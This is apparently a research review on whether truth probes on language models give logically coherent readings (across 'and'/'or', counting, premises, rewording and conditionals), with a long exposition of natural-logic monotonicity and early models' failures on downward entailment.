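Truth probes trained on single statements usually do better than chance at ranking true statements containing "and" or "or" above false ones, but few researchers have checked whether the reading for a compound statement fits the readings for its parts. Relevant premises tend to move a reading in the right direction, but irrelevant text moves it too. In the most direct test so far, readings were close to coherent, although the test's design made coherence fairly easy.

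### "And" and "or"

For any two statements A and B, coherent readings obey three rules:

- p(A and B) is no higher than p(A) or p(B).
- p(A or B) is no lower than p(A) or p(B).
- p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

A probe can label every statement correctly and still break these rules. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", 0.6 to "Dortmund is in Germany" and 0.8 to the two joined by "and". With a cut-off of 0.5, all three labels are right. But the conjunction can't be more probable than the statement about Dortmund, so its probability should be at most 0.6.

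Bao and colleagues measured the accuracy of probes on compound statements, not their coherence. They trained four types of probe on single statements, then tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.5 on both kinds of compound, but they did noticeably worse on "or" than on "and" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations.

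Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret. They had rewritten the "or" statements to repeat the subject in full, as the "and" statements did, so pronouns don't explain the gap. Another possible reason is that people seldom say "A or B" when they know A is true, so the model may have seen few such sentences in training.

Even a perfect AUROC on both sets wouldn't show that the readings distinguish "and" from "or". Imagine a probe that gives 0.1 when neither part is true, 0.5 when one is and 0.9 when both are, regardless of the connecting word. Its AUROC is 1.0 on each set, because it ranks "and" statements with two true parts above all other "and" statements, and "or" statements with no true parts below all other "or" statements. Yet if A is true and B is false, it gives 0.5 to both "A and B", which is false, and "A or B", which is true. Comparing those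 two readings directly would be a much better test.

### Counting

"Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" compactly combines "and", "or" and "not". Written out in full, it has one clause for each of the ten possible pairs of cities, joined by "or". Each clause places that pair in Germany and the other three cities outside it.

Poulis and colleagues tested such statements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on single-city statements transferred well to two statements joined by "and", and to counting statements about two cities, but did much worse on longer lists. Even a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city lists themselves.

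The model's activations therefore contained information about the longer lists that the two-city probe missed. Poulis and colleagues suspect that two-city statements allow a shortcut. To judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", a model can check whether both cities are in France, without counting.

Results for lists of intermediate length support this explanation. When Poulis and colleagues trained a new probe for each length, performance dropped at three cities and fell very little further at four or five. If the length of the statement were the main problem, the decline should have been more gradual. Probes also did worse on longer lists in the three other models they tested. However, they didn't ask the models for their own answers, so the model may often miscount, in which case 0.82 could be close to the best any probe could achieve.

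These results also concern accuracy. To test coherence, a researcher could probe all six versions of a five-city statement, from "exactly 0" to "exactly 5". Exactly one version is true, so the six readings should sum to 1.

### How premises change a reading

The simplest test of entailment is to probe two statements separately and check that the premise doesn't get a higher reading than its consequence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, instead placed a premise before a hypothesis in the same prompt and measured how the hypothesis's reading changed.

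The first dataset described pictures that the model couldn't see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet". The second dataset used school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a right or wrong answer as the hypothesis. The prompt labeled each premise correct or incorrect.

To get a reading, Schouten and colleagues probed the hypothesis twice, once followed by "correct" (x⁺) and once by "incorrect" (x⁻), and combined the results:

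p(h) = ½(1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)).

This formula forces the readings for a hypothesis and its denial to sum to 1, so the experiment couldn't reveal negation violations in the hypothesis, only inconsistent responses to the premises.

The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise produces:

PE = p(h after the affirmed premise) − p(h alone).

It should not be negative for a supporting premise or positive for a contradicting one. Schouten and colleagues also defined four consistency errors, each measured as a multiple of the premise effect:

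- **E1:** how far the reading moves after a premise made of random letters.
- **E2:** how far it moves after an unrelated premise.
- **E3:** how far a premise declared incorrect moves the reading in the same direction as the affirmed premise.
- **E4:** how far apart the readings are after the affirmed premise and after the same premise declared incorrect.

Suppose a hypothesis has a reading of 0.5 alone and 0.8 after a supporting premise, a premise effect of 0.3. If random letters move the reading to 0.65, E1 is 0.5. If declaring the premise incorrect moves it to 0.6, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67.

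Under E3, a model should accept the prompt's verdict on the premise, whereas under E4 it should ignore that verdict and rely on its own information about the premise. No probe can score zero on both, because the two errors always add up to at least 1.

These are the results for logistic regression probes, at the layer where each was most accurate:

| Model and data | Premises in training? | Layer | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
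|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, science | No | 16 | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Llama-2-7B, science | Yes | 18 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-13B, science | No | 17 | 93% | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Llama-2-13B, science | Yes | 17 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, pictures | No | 15 | 84% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, pictures | Yes | 21 | 94% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
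| Llama-2-13B, pictures | No | 23 | 93% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-13B, pictures | Yes | 17 | 98% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The average readings moved in the correct direction. For the Llama-2-7B science probe trained with premises, affirming the premises raised the average reading for entailed hypotheses from 0.50 to 0.92 and lowered the average for contradicted hypotheses to 0.10.

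But irrelevant text affected the readings far too much. An E1 of 1.04 means that random letters typically moved the reading about as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises halved this error in Llama-2-7B's science results. The larger model wasn't reliably more consistent, and some of its errors were much greater.

The scores for unrelated premises are harder to interpret. In the science data, these premises were distractors on the same subject as the question. One distractor for a question about fog was that difficulty seeing means lower visibility, which may bear on the answer. Random letters can't bear on it, so E1 is the clearer evidence of inconsistency.

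Declaring a premise incorrect had very different effects in the two datasets. In the science data, the Llama-2-7B probe trained with premises then gave entailed hypotheses an average of 0.60, not far above the 0.50 they got without a premise. That is reasonable, because losing one reason to believe an answer doesn't make it false. In the picture data, the corresponding probe still gave them 0.81, compared with 0.90 when the prompt affirmed the description.

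The low E4 here can't be due to the model relying on its own view of the premise, because it had no other information about the picture. A wrong description may still be partly right, which could justify a reading somewhat above 0.5, but a reading of 0.81 suggests that the word "incorrect" had too little effect.

In Llama-2-13B, choosing a layer meant trading off accuracy against overall errors. Science probes trained without premises had the lowest overall errors at layer 9, but were only 63% accurate there. Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer in Llama-2-7B where the reading was accurate but unaffected by the premises, and found none.

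Fine-tuning changed how the models handled premises that the prompt called incorrect. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B responded more in its later layers than the base version did to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with what it has learned. An overseer who wants to know what a model takes to be true would therefore have to account for what the earlier text asserts.

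### Moving the premise along the truth direction

To test whether the truth direction plays a role in this process, Schouten and colleagues altered Llama-2-13B's activations on the premises, using the science questions with affirmed premises. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards the false end of the truth direction. The shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false statement. They then read the hypothesis along the same direction.

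Readings for entailed hypotheses fell and those for contradicted hypotheses rose, as they should if the model now treated the premise as less true. The largest change was about ten percentage points, whereas affirmed premises had raised readings for entailed hypotheses by roughly 20 to 40 points in the most accurate probes. Most of the premises' influence therefore probably came through other mechanisms.

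This is evidence that the model uses the truth direction when it relates one statement to another. But some of the effect could be simple disruption, since blurring the premise would also pull high readings down and low readings up towards 0.5.

### The same claim in different words

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition also covers different wordings of the same claim. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of how well a probe can separate true from false statements after their wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth.

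On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as altered versions of the statements became less predictable to the model. Scores also fell across ten models and four datasets, but at very different rates. The score for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model, fell fastest, while Gemma-3-4B's barely fell at all. More capable models therefore weren't more robust to changes in wording, although greater capability had helped with negation in Bao and colleagues' tests.

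Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so the decline doesn't come from probes failing to transfer from normal to unusual text. They conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles the models' training data. Negation was an exception and didn't reduce the nonlinear probe's AUROC. They take this as a sign that the negation failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probes, not the models' representations.

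But some of these changes may not preserve meaning. A typo can turn one name into another, and a machine translation can be wrong. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because they found it hard to generate ones that were both faithful and unusual enough.

As with negation, AUROC doesn't measure whether the two wordings of a statement get the same reading. A probe could be equally accurate on both versions and still misclassify entirely different statements in each.

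*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes the more direct approach of training several probes together on many rephrasings of related claims and penalizing readings that are inconsistent with each other. If the penalty stays large, the model may have no belief about those claims, or the probes may have failed to find it. We can conclude less from a small penalty, because the probes are trained to minimize it, as in CCS.

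### Statements that are neither true nor false

The rule that p(s) and p(not s) sum to 1 assumes that every statement is either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", may be neither.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* therefore labels each statement true, false or neither. Its method, sAwMIL, examines every token in a statement and trains one classifier per label. It then converts the classifiers' outputs into probabilities T, F and N, which sum to 1.

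Negation should swap T and F and leave N unchanged. It follows that

T(s) + T(not s) = T(s) + F(s) = 1 − N(s).

If a statement about Staakess has T = 0.05, F = 0.05 and N = 0.90, the T readings for the statement and its negation should sum to 0.10. A two-way test would wrongly count this as a large violation because it requires a sum of 1.

But a model whose training data never mentioned the real city of Bissau may be unable to classify the claim that Bissau is in Congo, even though the claim is either true or false. Readings of 0.5 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation would express that uncertainty coherently. The sum rule therefore still applies to such claims and fails only for statements that have no truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put both kinds of statement in their "neither" category, which they define as too little support in the model's knowledge for either the statement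 or its negation.

Across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't opposites. They concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis.

The result is also compatible with a single truth axis plus a separate axis for how familiar the names are. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth and the second familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements about invented places at (0, −2). For each group, take the direction to it from the average of the other two. This direction is (1.5, 1.5) for true statements and (−1.5, 1.5) for false ones. The two are at right angles, although truth varies along only one axis. The result therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that gives opposite scores to statements and their negations.

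Probes with only two labels often misclassified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when they could abstain. A high reading from such a probe may therefore mean little when a statement concerns something the model has never encountered.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much the treatment of these statements affects readings for ordinary facts. They first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. Then they retrained it with invented or fictional statements labelled as true, and counted the real truths that lost their "true" label:

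| Topic | Invented statements labelled true | Fictional statements labelled true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The fictional statements were about things that probably appeared in the models' training data, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants. The percentages are shares of all the true test statements. Nearly half of the word definitions that the probe had originally labelled true lost that label.

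The result for word definitions may be inflated because that dataset contained more invented statements than true ones. But it also contained about as many fictional statements as true ones, and these had a much smaller effect, so the number of statements alone doesn't explain why invented ones were more disruptive.

Dies and colleagues also put 100 invented statements in a prompt and asked the models directly about real facts. The models stopped answering "true" for 21% to 36% of true statements, compared with 18% to 26% when the added statements were fictional. The baseline prompt had no added statements, so some of the change may be due to the longer prompt.

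Neither experiment measured logical coherence. Retraining with different labels changes the probe but not the model. The losses show that the probe's reading of a fact can depend on how researchers label unrelated statements, so researchers testing consistency should report how such statements were handled in the probe's training data.

### A direct test of coherence

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It uses three-way probes to compare the readings for two statements, P and x, with the reading for the sentence "Given x, P". The test covers 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and the same three topics.

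In the logic they adopted, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false when x is false. Otherwise it has the same value as P. Coherent readings must therefore satisfy

- T(P given x) ≤ T(P),
- F(P given x) ≤ F(P),
- F(x) ≤ N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x).

The first rule may look odd, since learning that Anna owns a poodle should make it certain that she owns a dog. Suppose she owns a poodle with probability 0.5 and a dog with probability 0.6. "Given that Anna owns a poodle, she owns a dog" is then true with probability 0.5, neither true nor false with probability 0.5, and never false. Dividing the probability that it is true (0.5) by the probability that it is either true or false (also 0.5) gives the ordinary conditional probability of 1.

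For each pair of statements, the researchers calculated the smallest adjustment that would make all nine probabilities coherent. Few pairs were exactly coherent, but the median adjustment was small, from 0.015 to 0.062 across the three topics.

This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. It included only pairs in which the probe had labelled P true and had not labelled x false. When x is very unlikely to be false, the rules allow "Given x, P" to have nearly the same reading as P, so a probe that ignored "Given x" would come close to passing. The probe for these sentences was also trained on labels that followed the same logic. Pairs where the model rejects x would be a harder test, because the reading should then move to "neither".

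Testing statements in pairs can also miss contradictions among three or more. For example, "Exactly one of A and B is true", "Exactly one of B and C is true" and "Exactly one of A and C is true" can't all be true, although any two of them can.

The same experiment found further signs that irrelevant text affects readings. For each statement that the probe labelled true, the researchers counted how often its reading stayed above a threshold after they added "Given x". The threshold was the lowest "true" probability among all the statements labelled true. In the median model, readings stayed above it for an average of 88% of the added statements about cities, 74% for word definitions and 71% for medical uses. Most of the added statements concerned unrelated facts and should have made little difference. Some losses were inevitable, though, because even a tiny change can push a reading below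 the threshold if it starts close to it.

These shifts were related to the models' behaviour, so they aren't just noise in the probe. The researchers repeatedly challenged the models about statements that had similar initial readings. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, the models' answers changed more, on average, for statements whose readings had been less stable.

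## How does natural logic determine which inferences hold?

Natural logic determines whether one sentence entails another by checking how a new word relates to the word it replaces and where in the sentence the replacement occurs. Replacing "dog" with "animal" preserves truth in "A dog barked" but not in "No dog barked". The method is convenient for writing coherence tests because it doesn't require knowing whether either sentence is true.

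### Reasoning on sentences as worded

*Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar* (Sánchez Valencia, 1991) defines natural logic as a proof system based on grammatical form. The usual alternative is to translate sentences into a formal language such as first-order logic and reason with the formulas, but no systematic translation exists. For example, "All men are perceptive" and "Every man is perceptive" correspond to the same formula, yet some English speakers take "All men are not perceptive" to mean that not all men are, and "Every man is not perceptive" to mean that none is.

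Translating sentences into first-order logic also works badly in practice. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) reports that a 2005 program that did this found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems in a test of everyday inference.

Natural logic has medieval roots, although logicians worked out the modern version in the 1980s and 1990s. According to van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, medieval logicians could already handle inferences such as "All horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails", so it was unfair of teachers to use this example to illustrate the weakness of pre-modern logic. The inference only requires replacing the second "horse" in the trivial truth "All horse tails are horse tails" with the more general "animal".

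### Upward, downward or neither

To define monotonicity precisely, we can treat a sentence with a gap as a function f, as Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, do. The function takes a term and returns a sentence. Write X ≤ Y if everything that is X is also Y, so that raspberries ≤ fruit. The gap is

- **upward-entailing** if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X ≤ Y,
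- **downward-entailing** if f(Y) entails f(X) whenever X ≤ Y,
- **non-monotone** if neither of these holds.

For example, the gap in "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" is downward-entailing. Someone who ate no fruit ate no raspberries.

The table gives the monotonicity direction for common expressions. For quantifiers such as "every", the first position is the noun and the second is the predicate. The last three expressions have only one position here, the phrase or clause they apply to.

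| Expression | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward |
| at least n | upward | upward |
| every | downward | upward |
| not every | upward | downward |
| no | downward | downward |
| at most n | downward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| few (fewer than half) | neither | downward |
| exactly n | neither | neither |
| not | downward | – |
| without | downward | – |
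| if (the if-clause) | downward | – |

These directions follow from what the quantifiers mean. "Every A is B" means that all the As are in the set of Bs. Removing some As or adding some Bs can't change that, so the noun position is downward-entailing and the predicate position is upward-entailing.

"Most A are B" means that more As are Bs than are not. Suppose a kennel has four poodles, which all bark, and six beagles, which don't. "Most poodles bark" is true, but "Most dogs bark" is false, so the noun position after "most" isn't upward-entailing. If the beagles bark and the poodles don't, "Most dogs bark" is true and "Most poodles bark" is false, so the position isn't downward-entailing either. The same two cases show that the noun position after "few" is also non-monotone, if "few" means fewer than half.

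"Exactly three" is non-monotone for a different reason. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, note that it means "at least three and at most three". "At least three" is upward-entailing and "at most three" is downward-entailing, so a replacement that preserves the truth of one can make the other false.

The entry for "if" is the least secure. In van Benthem's convincing example, "If you ever feel an ache, I will cure it" entails the same promise about a headache. But "If you add sugar, the tea will taste good" doesn't seem to entail "If you add sugar and salt, the tea will taste good". People often take an if-clause to describe normal circumstances, and an added detail can change those circumstances. Tests of logical consistency should therefore use such sentences sparingly.

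### Marking a sentence

Most sentences contain several of these expressions, and their effects combine. To find the direction of each position, we mark the sentence from the outside in:

1. Mark the whole sentence +.
2. Move inwards through its grammatical structure. A phrase in an upward-entailing position keeps the mark of the larger phrase around it, and a phrase in a downward-entailing position gets the opposite mark.
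3. Mark a phrase in a non-monotone position with a dot. Everything inside that phrase also gets a dot.
4. Replace terms marked + with more general ones and terms marked − with more specific ones. Leave terms with a dot alone.

If there are no dots, a term's mark depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd. Here is the result for "Not every dog barks":

| Term | Effect of "not" | Effect of "every" | Mark | Possible replacement |
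|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | flips + to − | flips − to + | + | animal |
| barks | flips + to − | none | − | barks loudly |

"Not every dog barks" entails "Not every animal barks" and "Not every dog barks loudly", because a dog that doesn't bark is an animal that doesn't bark, and it doesn't bark loudly either. But it doesn't entail "Not every poodle barks", because the dogs that don't bark could all be beagles.

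Icard and Moss illustrate the same principle with arithmetic. We can tell which of −(7 + 2⁻³) and −(7 + 2⁻⁴) is larger without calculating either. Since 3 is less than 4, −4 is less than −3. Raising 2 to a power and adding 7 both preserve the order, so 7 + 2⁻⁴ is less than 7 + 2⁻³. The outer minus sign reverses the order again, so −(7 + 2⁻⁴) is larger. The two reversals cancel, as those from "not" and "every" did for "dog".

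Ordinary sentences often reverse the direction of entailment twice, which restores the original direction. "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport", because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction. Inferences can also replace one quantifier with another. In Sánchez Valencia's system, "Most black horses run" entails "Some black horses run", because "most" is the stronger quantifier and stands in a position marked +.

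Sánchez Valencia proved that, within his formal grammar, every position marked + is upward-entailing and every position marked − is downward-entailing. Icard and Moss use a dot for expressions that are neither *in general*, so some positions marked with a dot still allow safe replacements. For example, "Exactly zero dogs bark" means the same as "No dogs bark" and allows the same replacements, but the general rule for "exactly n" permits none.

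The procedure depends on a correct grammatical analysis, and some sentences have more than one. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the natural reading, no mortal man can slay all of them. "Dragon" then lies inside both "no" and "every" and gets a +, so the sentence entails that no mortal man can slay every animal. On another reading, no mortal man can slay any dragon. "Dragon" then gets a −, and we can replace it only with a more specific term, such as "green dragon".

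Five of the seven words have the same mark on both readings. We can replace "man" with "Dutchman", for instance, without deciding which reading the speaker meant. Someone writing test sentences can avoid the ambiguity by replacing words in these positions.

### Seven relations

"Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle" because poodles are dogs and nothing is both a cat and a dog. Replacing "cat" with a more general or more specific term can't explain this inference, since neither "cat" nor "poodle" is more general than the other.

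MacCartney and Manning therefore extended natural logic to cover exclusion. Any two terms X and Y divide the world into four regions: things that are both, only X, only Y, or neither. Each region may be empty or not, which gives 16 possible patterns. In nine of them, one of the terms applies to nothing or to everything. MacCartney and Manning leave these out because such terms are rare in everyday speech, and seven relations remain:

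| Relation of X to Y | Definition | Example | Relation of "not X" to "not Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same things are X and Y | couch, sofa | equivalence |
| Forward entailment | Every X is Y, but not the reverse | crow, bird | reverse entailment |
| Reverse entailment | Every Y is X, but not the reverse | European, French | forward entailment |
| Negation | Everything is exactly one of the two | human, nonhuman | negation |
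| Alternation | Nothing is both, and some things are neither | cat, dog | cover |
| Cover | Everything is at least one, and some things are both | animal, nonhuman | alternation |
| Independence | None of the above | hungry, hippo | independence |

The same relations apply to sentences when we compare the situations in which each is true. "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is a dog" are in alternation, because they can't both be true but can both be false. Two sentences are in cover if at least one must be true and both can be true.

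The last column shows how "not" *projects* each relation, meaning how the relation changes when both terms are put inside the same larger expression. "Not" is downward-entailing, so it swaps forward and reverse entailment. It also turns alternation into cover. For example, nothing is both a cat and a dog, so everything is either a non-cat or a non-dog, and some things, such as rabbits, are both.

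Other expressions project these relations differently. The predicate position of "every" preserves alternation, so "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late" can't both be true, provided there was at least one person. "Some" turns alternation into independence, so "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true, and neither implies anything about the other.

### Joining the steps

A proof in this system is a series of edits that turn the premise into the conclusion. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word or phrase. For each edit, we look up the relation between the old and new wording, project it through the rest of the sentence, and combine the result with the results of earlier edits.

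MacCartney and Manning call this combination a join. If X has one relation to Y and Y has another to Z, the join is whatever follows about X and Z. Here are six of the 49 entries in their table:

| X to Y | Y to Z | X to Z | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | Forward entailment | Forward entailment | poodle, dog, animal |
| Negation | Negation | Equivalence | human, nonhuman, human |
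| Alternation | Negation | Forward entailment | fish, human, nonhuman |
| Forward entailment | Negation | Alternation | crow, bird, non-bird |
| Negation | Alternation | Reverse entailment | nonhuman, human, fish |
| Alternation | Alternation | Undetermined | cat, dog, rabbit |

The last entry is undetermined because we can't tell how cats relate to rabbits just from knowing that neither are dogs. If Z were "Siamese cat" instead of "rabbit", both steps would still be alternation, but the relation from X to Z would be reverse entailment.

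MacCartney and Manning's proof about Stimpy takes three edits:

| Sentence | Edit | Relation to previous sentence | Relation to "Stimpy is a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a dog | "cat" becomes "dog" | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | "dog" becomes "poodle" | forward entailment | forward entailment |

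The first edit replaces "cat" with "dog", an incompatible term, so the relation is alternation. The next edit inserts "not", which negates the new sentence, and joining alternation with negation gives forward entailment. The last edit replaces "dog" with "poodle". The relation from "dog" to "poodle" is reverse entailment, but "not" changes it to forward entailment between the sentences. Joining two forward entailments gives another, so the premise entails the conclusion.

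The proof includes the intermediate sentence "Stimpy is a dog", which is false if the premise is true. This is not a problem because each step establishes only how two sentences are related, not whether either is true.

### Where the method fails

MacCartney and Manning's system infers "some" from "every", but in standard modern logic this inference can fail when the category is empty. If the house contains no dogs, "Every dog in the house is asleep" is true and "Some dog in the house is asleep" is false. The inference is valid only if there is at least one dog in the house, an assumption that logicians call existential import.

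Less obvious proofs can also depend on the assumption that a noun applies to something. Icard and Moss derive "Not every porcupine is diurnal" from "Every porcupine is nocturnal", but if there were no porcupines, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The step from "most" to "some" doesn't have this problem under Sánchez Valencia's definition, since "Most A are B" is false when there are no As. Test designers can avoid the problem by choosing nouns that plainly apply to something.

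Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik treat the predicate after "few" as downward-entailing, so "Few Amsterdammers ride a bike to work" entails "Few Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work". This holds if "few" has the same threshold in both sentences, but the threshold can depend on how many people we expect. Suppose that 10% of a town's residents cycle to work where we would expect half, and that 9% ride heavy bikes where we would expect 1%. It is then natural to say that few people cycle, but not that few ride heavy bikes.

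Van Benthem makes a similar point about "many", which is upward-entailing in both positions if it means "more than some fixed number", but in neither if the standard depends on what we are counting. He credits Chinese logicians of the Mohist school with observing that robbers are people, yet a place that abounds in robbers need not abound in people. "At most three" and "at least ten" are therefore safer test cases than "few" and "many".

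A natural logic proof can reach a wrong conclusion if it relies on a wrong relation between words. Deleting an adjective usually gives a more general term. For example, a red car is a car, but a former student isn't a student. A small elephant is an elephant but not a small animal, because what counts as small depends on the noun.

Verbs can be even harder to handle. MacCartney and Manning derive a contradiction between "We were not permitted to smoke" and "We smoked Cuban cigars", using a rule that people don't do what they aren't permitted to do. But people sometimes do things without permission, so both sentences could be true.

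Many everyday inferences depend on facts about the world. Icard and Moss give the example of concluding that a floor is very slippery because it is made of Teflon and coated with motor oil. Replacing words with related ones cannot turn the premise into the conclusion. MacCartney and Manning's method also has no general way to combine several premises.

**Lost information.** Seventeen of the 49 joins don't determine a single relation. This can block even simple proofs. "Not every dog barks" is equivalent to "Some dog doesn't bark", but consider what happens when we try to prove it:

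| Sentence | Relation to previous sentence | Relation to "Not every dog barks" |
|---|---|---|
| Every dog barks | negation | negation |
| Every dog doesn't bark (none barks) | alternation | reverse entailment |
| Some dog doesn't bark | forward entailment | undetermined |

Every step is correct, assuming that there are dogs. But joining reverse entailment with forward entailment leaves five possible relations, of which equivalence is only one. Longer proofs are more likely to lose information in this way. When MacCartney and Manning joined randomly chosen relations, no information remained after about five joins on average.

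These limits reduce the number of inferences the method can recognize more than they reduce its reliability on those it does recognize. MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog, a program based on the method, on a set of inference problems that linguists had designed. They left out problems with several premises, which made up about 44% of the set. NatLog classified 70% of the rest correctly, and when it predicted an entailment, it was right 89% of the time. It got all but one of the problems in the section on quantifiers right. On a collection of longer, more natural texts, its accuracy was only 59%.

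### Known relations between statements of unknown truth

A program that must judge arbitrary text runs into all these limits, but a test designer can choose sentences that avoid them. The designer also doesn't need to know which statements are true. For example, "No planet outside the solar system has animals" entails "No planet outside the solar system has birds", though nobody knows whether either is true.

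We can sometimes recognize an entailment even when it is unclear what would make the sentences true. Icard and Moss consider the claim that most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home. It is unclear whether someone who knows two foreign languages must speak both at home to count, or only one, but either way the claim entails that most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home or at work.

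Test pairs are also easy to produce in bulk. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* that even when a sentence contains many operators, their effects combine into one direction for each position. Once we have marked the direction of a gap in a sentence, we can insert any suitable pair of terms and tell which version entails the other. Fifty sentences with a gap and 200 pairs of terms give up to 10,000 test pairs from 250 judgements about directions and word meanings. Researchers have built several datasets for language models in this way, and the same pairs could be used to test truth probes.

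Automatic combination produces some strange sentences. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova and colleagues point out that replacing "person" with "Irishman" preserves truth in "I did not swim in a person". A model has probably seen few sentences like these, so if its readings violate the entailment, the strange wording may be the cause. A test designer should therefore also check that each combination makes sense.

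## Do language models track upward and downward entailment?

Language models tested in 2019 and 2020 mostly treated every position in a sentence as upward-entailing, unless they had extra training on downward inferences. Models with that training did much better, and their activations contained some of what natural logic requires. There is less evidence about current models, and most of it concerns "not". A literature search found no test of truth probes on "no", "few", "at most" or "without".

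### Early models got downward inferences backwards

In natural language inference, a standard task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis. For *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which contains 5,382 such pairs. Here are some of them:

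| Premise | Change in the hypothesis | Direction | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat on the chair | add "sleeping" | upward | no |
| Tom hardly ever listens to music | "music" becomes "rock 'n' roll" | downward | yes |
| At most three elephants are blue | "blue" becomes "navy blue" | downward | yes |
| Exactly one man ran quickly | remove "quickly" | neither | no |
| Every cook who is not a tall man ran | remove "tall" | upward, after two reversals | yes |

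Crowdworkers created about three-quarters of the pairs by making part of a sentence more specific. Yanaka and colleagues kept these pairs only if three other workers all gave the answer the monotonicity calculus predicted. Only 3,354 of 15,339 candidates passed, partly because some of the rewritten sentences were unnatural. Doubtful pairs are therefore unlikely to explain the models' failures on this part of MED.

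The models had learned from large general collections of inference problems, such as SNLI and MultiNLI. These are the results for BERT, an early transformer from Google:

| Training data | Upward | Downward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 59.9% |
| None (always giving the most common answer) | 65.5% | 63.3% | 99.3% |

Five of the six combinations of model and training data did better on upward inferences than on downward ones. The exception, an older network called BiMPM, did poorly on both. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone got far more downward inferences wrong than right.

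The training data explains much of this. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set. When they added HELP, about 36,000 automatically generated examples that are mostly downward, accuracy on downward inferences tripled. They also trained BERT on 5,000 upward and downward examples in varying proportions. BERT became better at downward inferences than upward ones once more than half the examples were downward, and training it on only one direction made it worse at the other.

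So BERT may have learned which answer was usually right without learning how a sentence's structure determines the direction of entailment. Adding HELP to the training data lowered its accuracy on sentences with two reversals from 74.2% to 28.7%. This would happen if BERT had learned to reverse its answer whenever it saw a word like "not" or "every". BERT also gave the same answers when Yanaka and colleagues replaced "few", which is downward-entailing, with "a few", which is upward-entailing.

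A model that explicitly uses the sentence's grammar did somewhat better than BERT. In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, Chen (2021) built a network that combines word vectors in the order given by a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Trained on HELP and a fifth of MultiNLI, it scored 81.4% on upward inferences and 74.5% on downward ones. Some of the improvement over BERT may come from the different mix of training data.

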